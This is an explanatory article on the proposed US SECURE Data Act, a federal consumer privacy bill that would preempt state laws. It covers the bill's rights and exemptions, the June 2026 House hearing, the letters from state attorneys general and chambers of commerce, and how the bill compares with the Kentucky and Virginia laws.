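# The SECURE Data Act and the opposition to it over privacy, AI and state preemption

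## What the SECURE Data Act says and where it came from

The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) is a Republican bill in the US Congress that would set one national standard for how businesses handle consumers' personal data and would override state laws on the same subject. Its full title is the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would be the main enforcer, but state attorneys general could also sue under the act.

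The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data at most businesses. Congress has legislated by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs medical providers and health insurers, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs banks and other financial institutions, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs data that websites collect from children under 13. None of these laws covers most of the data that a shoe retailer or a dating app holds on adults. Members of Congress have tried many times to pass a comprehensive law, but none of their bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House privacy working group* (2025) by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

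### State laws and the two kinds of preemption

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in June 2018, and other states followed. No state passed one in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, puts the total at 23 states as of November 13, 2026.

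Other totals differ largely because some include Florida. LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* notes that the IAPP leaves Florida's Digital Bill of Rights off its list because it is narrower than the other state laws. Alabama's governor signed that state's law on April 16, 2026, days before the federal bill appeared. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026) counted it as the 21st, while National Law Review's *The “Heart of Dixie” Embraces Consumer Privacy* (2026) counted it as the 22nd, "counting Florida". Supporters of the federal bill cited 22 at a House hearing in early June, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Vermont's governor signed that state's law on June 16, and LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* used the IAPP's method to reach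 23. Privacy World's *Oklahoma Act Relating to Data Privacy* (2026) put the total at 24 by mid-year, evidently by adding Florida to the same list.

As of January 1, 2026, 19 of these laws were in force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Indiana, Kentucky, and Rhode Island Enforce New Privacy Laws* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) lists later effective dates for the newest four, with Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws starting on January 1, 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's at the start of 2028. The four give consumers much the same rights but differ on which companies must comply. Alabama's law applies to businesses that handle the data of more than 25,000 residents, while Oklahoma's usual threshold is 100,000.

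A federal law's effect on state privacy laws depends on its approach to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor lets states require more than federal law does, while a federal ceiling does not. For example, if Congress gave companies 45 days to answer a consumer who asks for a copy of her data, a state could still require an answer within 30 days under a floor, but not under a ceiling, even if the state's rule came first. The SECURE Data Act is a ceiling because section 15 bars any state law that "relates to" its provisions. A ceiling also binds states that have not legislated yet. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, and its Office of Consumer Protection objected in June that the bill would stop the legislature from passing a stronger one later, as Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state from enacting* (2026) reported.

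### The working group

The bill came out of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection. A bipartisan attempt by members of both chambers to pass a privacy law had failed in 2024, when Cathy McMorris Rodgers chaired the committee. Her successor, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chose to start over, as Crowell & Moring's *House Committee Seeks Comment on New Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025) recounts. On February 12, 2025, he announced a data privacy working group led by the committee's vice chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania. Axios' *Energy and Commerce launches GOP data privacy group* (2025) reported that all its members were Republicans.

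In *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan took the membership as a sign that Republicans wanted one position of their own before pursuing major legislation. He also noted that the members were more likely to sit on subcommittees for health or communications than on the one that oversees the FTC. Two were in their first term. Of the members Zweifel-Keegan described, Jay Obernolte of California had the longest record on the subject and had often argued for preempting state laws.

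On February 21, 2025, the committee published a request for information, which anyone could answer in up to 3,500 words by April 7. In its announcement *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy*, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported receiving more than 250 written responses and meeting with more than 170 organizations. Guthrie and Joyce described the result there as "a consensus bill", but no Democrat sat on the working group or sponsored the bill. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call it "a partisan Republican bill" and an opening position that negotiation would probably change a good deal.

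Joyce sponsored the bill, and the other eight members of the working group cosponsored it: Russell Fry of South Carolina, Thomas Kean of New Jersey, Obernolte, Nick Langworthy of New York, Craig Goldman of Texas, Morgan Griffith of Virginia, Troy Balderson of Ohio and Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota. Four of the nine represent states with comprehensive privacy laws (California, New Jersey, Texas and Virginia). The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Judiciary Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction.

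The SECURE Data Act was officially introduced on April 21, 2026. Some accounts give April 22, because the committee announced the bill that day, together with the Financial Services Committee's companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act. That bill would update the privacy rules for banks and other financial institutions.

### Rights and consent

The bill takes its vocabulary from state privacy laws. In *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, traces the bill's structure to the Washington Privacy Act, a failed Washington State proposal that many other legislatures then used as a template. Among the laws based on that template, FPF places the bill closest to the narrower ones, such as those of Kentucky, Iowa, Tennessee, Utah and Alabama.

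The distinction between controllers and processors is central to the template. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a furniture shop hires a mailing company to send a catalogue to past customers, the shop is the controller and the mailing company is the processor. If the mailing company starts using the customer list for its own marketing product, it becomes a controller for that use. Most of the bill's duties fall on controllers. A processor must follow the controller's instructions and help it comply, under a contract that requires the processor to keep the data confidential and to delete or return it, as the controller directs, when the service ends.

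Section 2 gives consumers five rights against a controller. A person may:

1. find out whether a company is processing her data, and get a copy of it, unless that would reveal a trade secret;
2. correct inaccuracies;
3. delete data that she provided or that the company obtained about her;
4. receive the data she provided in a portable format, so that she can take it to another company;
5. opt out of targeted advertising, of the sale of her data, and of certain decisions that rest on profiling.

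The bill limits some of these rights. The right to a portable copy covers only data the consumer supplied, so a fitness app would have to export the weights a user typed in but could leave out a health score it had computed from them. The ordinary right of access would still cover the score. A company that got the data from someone else can satisfy a deletion request without deleting anything if it stops processing the data except for purposes the bill exempts. The bill defines a "sale" as an exchange for money. Many state laws, as FPF notes, add "other valuable consideration", which can cover a company that swaps its customer data for a free service.

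Targeted advertising means showing a person an ad based on their activity over time across unaffiliated websites or apps. It does not include ads that a shop chooses based on a person's behavior on its own site. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as when a supermarket's software infers from loyalty-card purchases that a customer has diabetes. People can opt out of profiling only for a few kinds of refusal that a company makes with no human involvement.

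A controller has 45 days to answer a consumer's request. It can take another 45 if the complexity or number of her requests makes that reasonably necessary, but it must tell her why within the first 45 days. If it refuses, it must give reasons and explain how to appeal, and it then has 60 days to decide the appeal. A consumer who is refused on day 45 and appeals at once could wait until day 105 for a final answer. The controller must then tell her how to complain to the FTC or a state attorney general. Each consumer gets two free requests a year for each right from each controller. After that, the controller may decline to act or charge a reasonable fee if she agrees to pay it.

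For sensitive data, by contrast, a company needs consent before processing it. Sensitive data includes data that discloses race or ethnic origin, religious belief, a health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status. It also includes genetic and biometric data used to identify someone, and data that locates someone within a radius of 1,750 feet. The biometric definition covers a fingerprint scan but excludes photographs, video, audio and any data generated from them, such as a face template made from a photograph. FPF counts this definition among the narrowest in the laws it compared.

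The bill also treats all personal data collected from anyone under 16 as sensitive. COPPA continues to govern children under 13. For those aged 13 to 15, the bill requires a parent's verifiable consent, and only a parent may exercise the five rights, so a 15-year-old could not ask an app to delete her own posts. State laws typically do not require parental consent above age 12. FPF also observes that the bill has no knowledge standard, which leaves open whether these duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a teenager or also when it should know.

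### Duties of companies

Section 3 begins with a data minimization rule, which limits the personal data a company may collect or use to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. A company must also publish a clear privacy notice before it processes anyone's data. The notice must state the categories of data, the purposes, how people can exercise their rights, and which categories of data go to other companies or to government bodies. Companies that sell data or use it for targeted advertising must disclose this conspicuously and explain how to opt out. A company may not charge people more or give them worse service because they used their rights, though it may still offer better terms through a loyalty program.

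Unusually, the notice must also state whether any personal data is "transferred to, processed in, stored in, or sold to" a covered nation, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. As the bill is worded, a "yes" would seem to be enough, without naming the country or the kind of data. The bill itself requires only this disclosure and does not ban transfers abroad. Section 9 makes the Secretary of Commerce the president's principal adviser on international data flows, responsible for supporting them and for working to reduce the risks that covered nations pose.

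Section 4 requires reasonable security, suited to the volume and sensitivity of the data. Section 5 covers data brokers, companies whose business is selling data about people who are not their own customers. The threshold for counting as a broker is half of annual revenue from such sales. Brokers would have to register with the FTC each year, and the agency would publish a searchable registry within 18 months of enactment.

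The FTC and the state attorneys general share enforcement. Before suing, either must give the company written notice and 45 days to fix the violation. The bill contains no private right of action, so an individual could not sue a company for breaking it.

### Codes of conduct

Section 8 would also let companies comply through a code of conduct. A group such as a trade association of app makers would write a code that meets or exceeds some or all of the bill's requirements, name an independent organization to administer it, and apply to the Secretary of Commerce for approval. The Secretary would have 90 days to publish the application for public comment and a year from receipt to decide, in consultation with the FTC. The Secretary would have to approve the code if the applicants show that it meets the bill's criteria, which include regular review by the independent organization and referral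 of violators to the FTC or a state attorney general.

A company that joins the code certifies its compliance on a public website. In return, it receives a rebuttable presumption that it complies with the parts of the law that the code covers, which an enforcer would need evidence to overcome. For data security, a company can instead qualify for a presumption by having state-of-the-art practices and a security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized risk framework.

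Withdrawing a code's approval would be difficult and slow. To start the process, the Secretary needs "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding legal standard, that the code has fallen short. The companies and the administering organization then have 180 days to propose a remedy, and the Secretary has 60 days to review it. With the notice periods at the end, a failing code could keep its status for about nine months after the first warning.

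The bill also treats certification under the Global Cross Border Privacy Rules System, an international scheme for companies that move data between countries, as participation in an approved code. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to check first whether the scheme's rules match the bill's. FPF compares the codes to the safe harbor programs under COPPA, which are approved self-regulatory programs run by industry groups, and finds a comparable defense in only one state, Tennessee. A separate set of voluntary codes would serve small businesses below the bill's thresholds. The law would not bind those businesses, so joining would mainly benefit their reputation.

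### Coverage and exemptions

Under Section 13, the Act covers a business that handles the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and has gross revenue of at least $25 million, adjusted for inflation. It also covers a business that handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers and earns at least a quarter of its revenue from selling that data. Neither count includes data used solely to complete a payment.

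These figures are higher than those in any state law, but FPF cautions against a direct comparison because the federal count is national. A retailer with $40 million in revenue and 30,000 customers in each of ten states would fall below a 100,000-person threshold in each state, but its 300,000 total customers would bring it under the federal bill. The revenue test, by contrast, can exclude companies with many users. An app with five million users and $10 million in revenue, all from advertising, would meet neither test, however much data it collected about those users.

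The bill covers telephone companies and other common carriers, which are normally outside the FTC's authority. It exempts government bodies, financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, health providers and insurers under HIPAA, charities and other 501(c)(3) nonprofits, and colleges and universities. These exemptions apply to whole entities, so a bank would be exempt even for data that the banking statute does not protect, such as the browsing records of people who visit its website without opening an account. Newer state laws tend to exempt only the regulated data, according to FPF, and would cover the bank's other records.

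The bill exempts some data regardless of who holds it, including health records and information about employees and job applicants. It also exempts credit reports, student records and driver's license data to the extent that other federal laws already govern them. Its definition of personal data excludes publicly available information and deidentified data, which no one can reasonably link to a person or device.

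Section 7 partly exempts pseudonymous data. An advertising firm might store browsing histories under random numbers and keep the key linking those numbers to people in a separate, protected system. The five rights would not apply to those histories, but the rules on minimization and security would. FPF thinks this arguably weakens the opt-out from targeted advertising, which often relies on such identifiers. FPF considers it debatable whether the exemption also removes the need for consent to process sensitive data. The exemption covers the "assertion" of a right, which suggests a request from the consumer.

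Section 11 lists activities that the bill does not restrict. Companies can cooperate with law enforcement, prevent fraud, fulfil contracts and supply what a customer has asked for. They can also collect, use or retain personal data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". Because the clause covers retention, a company could cite it in response to a deletion request. Similar exceptions are common in the state laws.

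Section 14 leaves COPPA, HIPAA, Gramm-Leach-Bliley and the Fair Credit Reporting Act in place. The Communications Act and the rules of the Federal Communications Commission would no longer apply to companies' handling of personal data, except for rules solely about emergency services. The section would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which restricts disclosure of what people rent or watch and lets them sue over violations.

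### Effective dates

Most of the bill would take effect two years after enactment, but sections 2, 4 and 5, on consumer rights, data security and data brokers, would take effect after one year. Read literally, the U.S. House of Representatives text therefore leaves a year in which those sections are in effect but the sections that define the terms, identify the covered businesses and authorize the FTC and the states to enforce the law are not. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, consumers would acquire their five rights on January 1, 2028, but no one could enforce them under section 12 until January 1, 2029. State laws would still apply during that year because preemption would also begin in 2029.

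## The June 2026 hearing and the letters against the bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade held the first hearing on the SECURE Data Act on June 3, 2026, six weeks after Joyce introduced the bill. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois is its senior Democrat. The members heard four witnesses and took no vote. *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026), published on Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited transcript of the hearing.

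### The four witnesses

In *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*, LaCasse wrote that three of the four witnesses generally supported the bill.

Kate Goodloe represented the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses. In *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (2026), she argued that the bill has the right structure because 21 of the 22 state privacy laws, all but California's, already use it. She warned that the state laws were diverging, with at least 30 amendments so far. She most emphasized the distinction between controllers and processors. When a member asked for an example, she described a gym (the controller) that keeps its membership records with a cloud storage company (the processor). A law that gave the storage company a controller's duties could force it to look through records it would otherwise never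 open. BSA's members are often processors, so they gain from a bill that puts most duties on controllers. Goodloe said little about whether those duties are strict enough. She told the members that no federal privacy bill would become law without support from both parties.

Ashli Watts heads the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business association. In *Written Testimony of Ashli Watts* (2026), she asked Congress to extend Kentucky's 2024 privacy law to the whole country so that small businesses would have one set of rules to follow. When Joyce asked her at the hearing how the Kentucky law was working, Watts replied, "It's working great so far," and added that it had taken effect in January. The law had been in force for only five months, and she gave no figures on complaints or enforcement.

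Tyler Bridegan, a partner at the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, ran privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general until the end of 2025. He told the members that he spoke for himself, not his firm or its clients. In *Statement of Tyler R. Bridegan* (2026), he argued that the bill's core rules, above all the requirement of consent for sensitive data, already work in the states, and that government agencies should enforce them. He cited as evidence two Texas settlements of more than $1 billion each and an Illinois settlement of more than $500 million. By his account, all three came from laws on biometric data, which are much narrower than the state laws the bill imitates. Illinois also lets individuals sue under its biometric law, and they have brought the big cases, so that settlement is better evidence for private lawsuits than for the government enforcement he recommended.

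Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit advocacy group, was the only opponent on the panel. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), she argued that the bill would let companies go on collecting whatever data they like as long as a privacy policy discloses it. She gave the example of her eight-year-old son's soccer teams, each of which requires her to download a new app. She can accept the app's terms, even if they allow the company to train AI systems on her data, or do without the app that has the schedule. She also argued that combining such weak rules with broad preemption would leave Americans worse off than having no federal privacy law at all, and that similar laws have spread through the states because of the technology industry's lobbying, not because they have helped consumers.

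Fitzgerald told the members that the bill is "weaker than the weakest state law". She made the same claim near the start of her written testimony, but near the end she called the bill weaker than "nearly every one" of the state laws. The second claim is easier to defend, because the bill requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, whereas the Utah and Iowa laws, two of the narrowest, required only notice and a chance to opt out when they were enacted. Those two laws also contradict Bridegan's statement that California was the only state without a consent rule.

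### The argument over a national standard

Bilirakis opened by saying it was unacceptable that people in states without a comprehensive privacy law lacked protection. He said the bill takes "the best ideas of the state privacy laws". Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, named Kentucky's law as the model and pointed out that a Republican legislature passed it and a Democratic governor signed it. Joyce said his working group had spent 15 months looking for an approach that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". He offered to work with Democrats on the text from then on.

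Schakowsky objected that Republicans had left Democrats out until then, and said the bill protects companies, not people. She gave most of her opening time to Kevin Mullin of California, who began his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) with examples of data that companies trade, such as whether someone has visited an abortion clinic.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, gave the most detailed criticism from a member. In *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026), the published version of his remarks, he said Republicans had assembled the bill from "industry-friendly state privacy laws that have been pushed by Big Tech". He said it would end both Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and the system that lets Californians delete their data from all data brokers in one step.

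Pallone would accept preemption only if the federal law exceeded the strongest protections of any state. He praised two earlier bipartisan proposals that would also have overridden state laws, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. EPIC supported both proposals for much the same reason, although it disliked their preemption provisions.

Republicans were aiming lower. Obernolte told Fitzgerald that the working group had wanted to be "somewhere in the middle, not the strongest, not the weakest". The committee's Republicans left out the last six words when they quoted him in *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law*. His description supports part of the opponents' case, because if the national standard is in the middle and no state may exceed it, people in states with stronger laws lose some protections.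 FPF's comparison, which puts the bill closest to the narrower state laws, suggests that more than half of the states with privacy laws could have stronger protections than the bill.

Obernolte's better argument was that most states have no comprehensive privacy law. He asked how their residents could be better off with no bill. Fitzgerald answered that most businesses already offer access, correction and deletion to customers in all 50 states, because so many states require it. She also told Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, that once Congress had passed a privacy law, it would treat the subject as finished for decades. Her first answer is weak because a company that offers deletion voluntarily can stop, and a customer in a state without a privacy law has no general right to insist. She also gave no figures on how many companies do this. Her claim that the bill is worse than nothing is much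 more plausible for someone in Maryland or California than for someone in Ohio.

The members and witnesses also disagreed about where the state laws came from. Fitzgerald said that technology companies had drafted the Washington State proposal behind most of them and had then taken it to Virginia and other legislatures. Guthrie replied that the federal bill "absolutely was not" produced that way. Joyce presented a May 2022 press release in which the consumer group Consumer Reports welcomed Connecticut's new law for its "real privacy protections". He said that Connecticut had used the same model, so consumer groups were now changing their standards.

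The press release only partly supports Joyce. In the passage he read out, Consumer Reports contrasted Connecticut's law with the "weak bills" that large technology companies had promoted in the states that year. Fitzgerald's written testimony also cites the group's opposition to Kentucky's bill in 2024, and Guthrie named Kentucky's law as the model.

Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, came closest to describing a deal. He said that if Congress wanted stronger preemption, people must at least be able to get a court order against a violation and recover their lawyers' fees. Otherwise, he said, enforcement would vary from state to state as the laws do now, depending on how many complaints each attorney general chose to pursue. Fitzgerald noted that the 2022 proposal, which the committee approved 53 to 2, had included a limited right to sue. Republicans showed no interest in such a right. Russ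 Fulcher of Idaho said that law firms had filed more than 4,600 suits that treat ordinary website tools, such as cookies, as illegal wiretaps.

Other Democrats defended particular protections. Kim Schrier of Washington worried about her state's health data law, and Marc Veasey of Texas asked who would act against a company that used personal data to discriminate. Mullin asked Bridegan about Texas's suit against an insurer over drivers' location data, and why such a company should get 45 days to fix a violation without penalty when no one could take back the data it had already sold.

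### Republican doubts about consent

Two Republicans asked pointed questions about how the bill would work, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that online consent is real. He read out the definition of consent in Bridegan's testimony, which requires agreement to be specific, informed and unambiguous, and said that he had often skipped through dozens of pages of terms to check the box at the bottom. He asked how a company that takes data from millions of people would get informed agreement from each of them.

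Bridegan replied that clicking "accept all" would not count as consent. His office in Texas had expected a separate disclosure telling people, for example, that the company was collecting their location. Two sentences could be enough. The company also had to prove it had obtained consent. Bentz still thought this "highly unlikely" to happen in practice, and mentioned his state's poor reading scores.

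Bridegan's answer fits Texas law better than it fits the bill. Under the Texas statute, consent does not include accepting broad terms of use or agreeing because of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people toward one choice, such as a large bright "accept" button next to a tiny "disagree". Fitzgerald pointed out later in the hearing that the bill contains neither exclusion. An enforcer would have to persuade a court that the bill's general definition of consent rules out both practices.

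Kat Cammack of Florida asked each witness whether people who sign up for a service should have to opt in to the use of their nonsensitive data or opt out of it. Bridegan and Goodloe chose opt-out, which is the bill's approach. Fitzgerald wanted companies to limit what they collect, so that consumers would not have to manage it all through pop-ups. Watts evidently answered that Kentucky's law "would be opt-in". Hendrix prints these words as part of Fitzgerald's reply, but Cammack immediately said that she agreed with Watts. "I think there should be a blatant opt-in," she said, before companies share people's data.

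Watts's answer does not match her written testimony, in which she said Kentucky's law has the same framework as the bill, with an opt-out for sales and targeted advertising and an opt-in only for sensitive data. Cammack had therefore endorsed a rule stricter than either the bill or Kentucky's law. Under that rule, a shop would need a customer's permission to sell even their purchase history, which would be a large change to the bill. But neither Cammack nor Bentz publicly opposed the bill. Cammack praised it for building on state laws, and Bentz later agreed with Watts that a patchwork of rules favors the largest companies.

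### AI and competition with China

Democrats treated AI as a reason for stricter privacy rules. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said that anyone could buy a person's data from a broker and use an AI model to combine it with other records. The model could then infer the person's income, sexual orientation or place of worship, even if the person had never disclosed them. When Trahan asked about the risks, Fitzgerald replied, "AI is turbocharging the ability for companies to make inferences about consumers." Fitzgerald said these inferences lead to discrimination and to surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to estimate how much each customer is willing to pay. She thought a strong privacy law would be a first step against such harms but would not address all of them.

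Fitzgerald offered no measurements of how much AI has added to what companies could already infer. She told Pallone that a supermarket could comply with the bill by disclosing in its privacy policy that it uses personal data to personalize prices. Pallone spoke of chatbots that tailor recommendations to people's "unconscious wants" and said the bill would forever bar states from acting on the harms of new technologies. Yvette Clarke of New York objected that the bill does nothing about discriminatory automated decisions and would override state civil rights laws. When Veasey asked the other witnesses about civil rights, Goodloe said BSA had supported legislation on such AI issues but left it to Congress to decide whether to include it in a privacy bill.

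No Republican member mentioned AI in Hendrix's transcript. Republicans spoke of innovation in general, as Guthrie did in the most widely quoted remark of the day: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Roll Call printed the second sentence as "We're competing with China to regulate", almost certainly in error, since both IANS and Hendrix have "innovate" and Guthrie used that word again when he repeated the contrast later in the hearing. He added that the United States did not want to be China either.

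To support the comparison with Europe, Guthrie said that the two economies were the same size 20 years ago and that the American one is now twice as large. He acknowledged many reasons for the gap, including energy policy and Britain's departure from the European Union. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect only in 2018, so it cannot explain much of a gap that opened over two decades.

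### The letters

State officials had begun to organize against the bill before the hearing. On April 27 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) wrote to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its executive director, Tom Kemp, urged Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). He objected that it would cancel Californians' existing rights, including the use of a deletion tool through which more than 280,000 residents had already sent requests to data brokers. It would also let companies keep data for as long as they wished and stop honoring opt-out signals, the browser settings that tell every website not to sell a visitor's data.

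CalPrivacy has its own stake in the bill, which would leave enforcement to the FTC and the attorneys general and so end the agency's power to enforce California's privacy laws. Its opposition was also predictable, because LaCasse reported that the agency's board directed staff in 2022 to oppose any federal privacy bill that would preempt Californians' rights under state law. The letter's details are useful, but readers can learn little from CalPrivacy's opposition alone about how this bill compares with earlier ones.

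A larger group wrote on June 2, the day before the hearing. The state attorneys general's letter, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), went to the party leaders in Congress and to senior members of two committees. It has 18 signatories from 17 states: 16 attorneys general, Kemp, and Mana Moriarty, who directs Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection. LaCasse wrongly described the signatories as 18 attorneys general, and Maui Now mistakenly left Delaware, New Jersey and New York off its list.

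The officials asked Congress to reject the bill and to make any federal privacy law a floor. They cited HIPAA and COPPA as laws that leave states room to respond to new technology. In 2013, for instance, California extended its medical privacy law to software that stores medical information, such as a fitness app with a record of the user's diabetes. The officials' position goes further than that of Pallone, who would accept a ceiling above the strongest state law. Even a high ceiling could have prevented California from making that change on its own.

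Most of the letter concerns specific provisions:

- The phrase "relates to" in the preemption clause could reach much older laws, such as those on data breaches or the home addresses of judges.
- The data minimization rule, as the officials read it, limits only what companies collect, and companies can get around the limit on use by disclosing every purpose they can think of.
- Health data counts as sensitive only if it reveals a diagnosis, so a list of symptoms would not qualify.
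- People would lose the right to opt out of profiling whenever a human took any part in the decision.
- The 45-day period to fix violations would never expire, and states could not seek civil penalties.

Fitzgerald made many of the same objections. She also criticized the lack of a private right of action, which the officials did not mention. They asked instead for stronger powers for public enforcers.

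State and local chambers of commerce responded the same day with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Secure Data Act State and Local Chamber Letter* (2026), in which they asked the committee to advance the bill. Watts put the number of chambers at more than 120.

Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) called the state officials a "coalition of Democrats", which is nearly right. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, is a Republican first appointed in 2021 by a Republican governor, Chris Sununu. The other 15 attorneys general are Democrats or, in New Jersey's case, the appointee of a Democratic governor. Kemp and Moriarty run agencies and do not hold partisan office. Some Democrats did not sign, including the attorneys general of Colorado and Rhode Island, which both have comprehensive privacy laws. Eight of the 17 states whose officials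 signed had no such law to defend at the time. Virginia had one, and its attorney general, Jay Jones, signed the letter even though the bill derives partly from Virginia's law.

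## Kentucky, Virginia and the case for one national standard

Virginia was the first state to enact the kind of privacy law the SECURE Data Act follows. The Virginia law's text goes back to the Washington Privacy Act, which Washington State's legislature took up in 2019 but never passed. Virginia's legislature passed its bill in early 2021, about six weeks after it was introduced, according to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025), two advocacy groups that graded the state privacy laws. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office at the time.

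Colorado, also under Democratic control, enacted a law on the same model later in 2021. Republican states then adopted the model, starting with Utah, which passed a narrower version in 2022. Iowa, Indiana and Tennessee followed in 2023. Connecticut's 2022 law added a duty to honor opt-out signals, and several Democratic states copied that version. Kentucky passed House Bill 15 in 2024. LegiScan's *KY HB15* (2024) lists seven Republican sponsors and one Democrat, and Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, signed the bill that April.

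### The supporters' case

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, bases its case on this history. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, Crenshaw (2026) calls the shared model the "Consensus Privacy Approach" and counts 20 states that have enacted it. Eleven Republican and nine Democratic governors signed those laws, and 1,449 Republican and 1,119 Democratic legislators supported them. In the Chamber's view, Congress would be extending to everyone rules that both parties have already accepted. Goodloe argued much the same for the Business Software Alliance in June, and K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) reports endorsements from more than 50 business associations besides the Chamber.

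The most persuasive part of the case concerns people whose states have no such law. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* (2026), Crenshaw put their number at 150 million, compared with 135 million in the 20 states. His figure is about right. The country has about 340 million people. Roughly 45 million of them live in California and Maryland, which Crenshaw (2026) had described in January as outliers with stricter laws, and five million live in Louisiana and Vermont, whose laws are new. Subtracting these two groups and the 135 million leaves about 155 million people.

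The true number could be higher. Crenshaw lists Florida among the states that follow the consensus, but Florida's law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, so it doesn't apply to most companies that hold data on Floridians.

The change would be substantial for these people. Someone in Ohio who records her blood sugar in a diabetes app now depends largely on the company's own policy. Under the bill, a covered company would need her consent before processing data that reveals her diagnosis, and she could have the data deleted. Residents of some states that already have privacy laws would gain too. Crenshaw says Utah and Iowa lack explicit opt-outs from targeted advertising and profiling. He is right about profiling, but Utah's law does let residents opt out of targeted advertising.

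Supporters also prefer public enforcement to private lawsuits. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) argues that expert agencies would enforce the law more consistently, and that private suits raise costs and take money away from compliance. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers a single federal rule to be less government because it removes duplicate regulation. Crenshaw, like Fulcher at the June hearing, points to the thousands of wiretapping suits over website tools, more than 2,000 of them against retailers, health care facilities and financial firms. But those suits rely on statutes written against telephone eavesdropping, not on the comprehensive state privacy laws.

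The vote count is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Crenshaw's 20 states include New Jersey and Oregon, whose laws require companies to honor opt-out signals. FPF lists 12 states with that requirement. Excluding California and Maryland leaves ten, so about half of the "consensus" states have adopted a protection that the bill omits. The legislators were also voting for state laws that they could later amend, and none of them voted to give up that power. Kentucky amended its law in 2025, before it took effect, and again in 2026 with the General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy*.

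### The bill beside the Virginia and Kentucky laws

The SECURE Data Act and the Kentucky and Virginia laws all give people the right to access, correct and delete their data, get a portable copy of it and opt out of certain uses, and all three require consent for sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Kentucky Passes Comprehensive Privacy Bill* lists categories of sensitive data for Kentucky that nearly match the federal bill's, from religious beliefs to precise location. The three texts differ mostly in what companies must do without a consumer's request and in what happens when companies break the law.

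| | SECURE Data Act | Virginia | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage test | More than 200,000 people nationwide and $25 million in revenue | 100,000 state residents | 100,000 state residents |
| Parental consent | Under 16 | Under 13 | Under 13 |
| Opt-out from profiling | Fully automated denials of health care, rental housing or a job | Significant decisions, including on loans and insurance | Significant decisions, if solely automated |
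| Impact assessments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to cure | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Enforcers | FTC and state attorneys general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Data broker registry | Yes | No | No |

The bill is stronger than both state laws in a few respects. It creates a registry of data brokers, which neither state law does, although five states have one under separate laws. It covers telephone companies nationwide and adds the FTC as a second enforcer. Because the bill treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, the agency could seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In Kentucky, the attorney general can seek up to $7,500 for each violation that a company fails to cure, according to insideARM. Under the bill, state attorneys general could recover damages and restitution but would lose the power to seek civil penalties.

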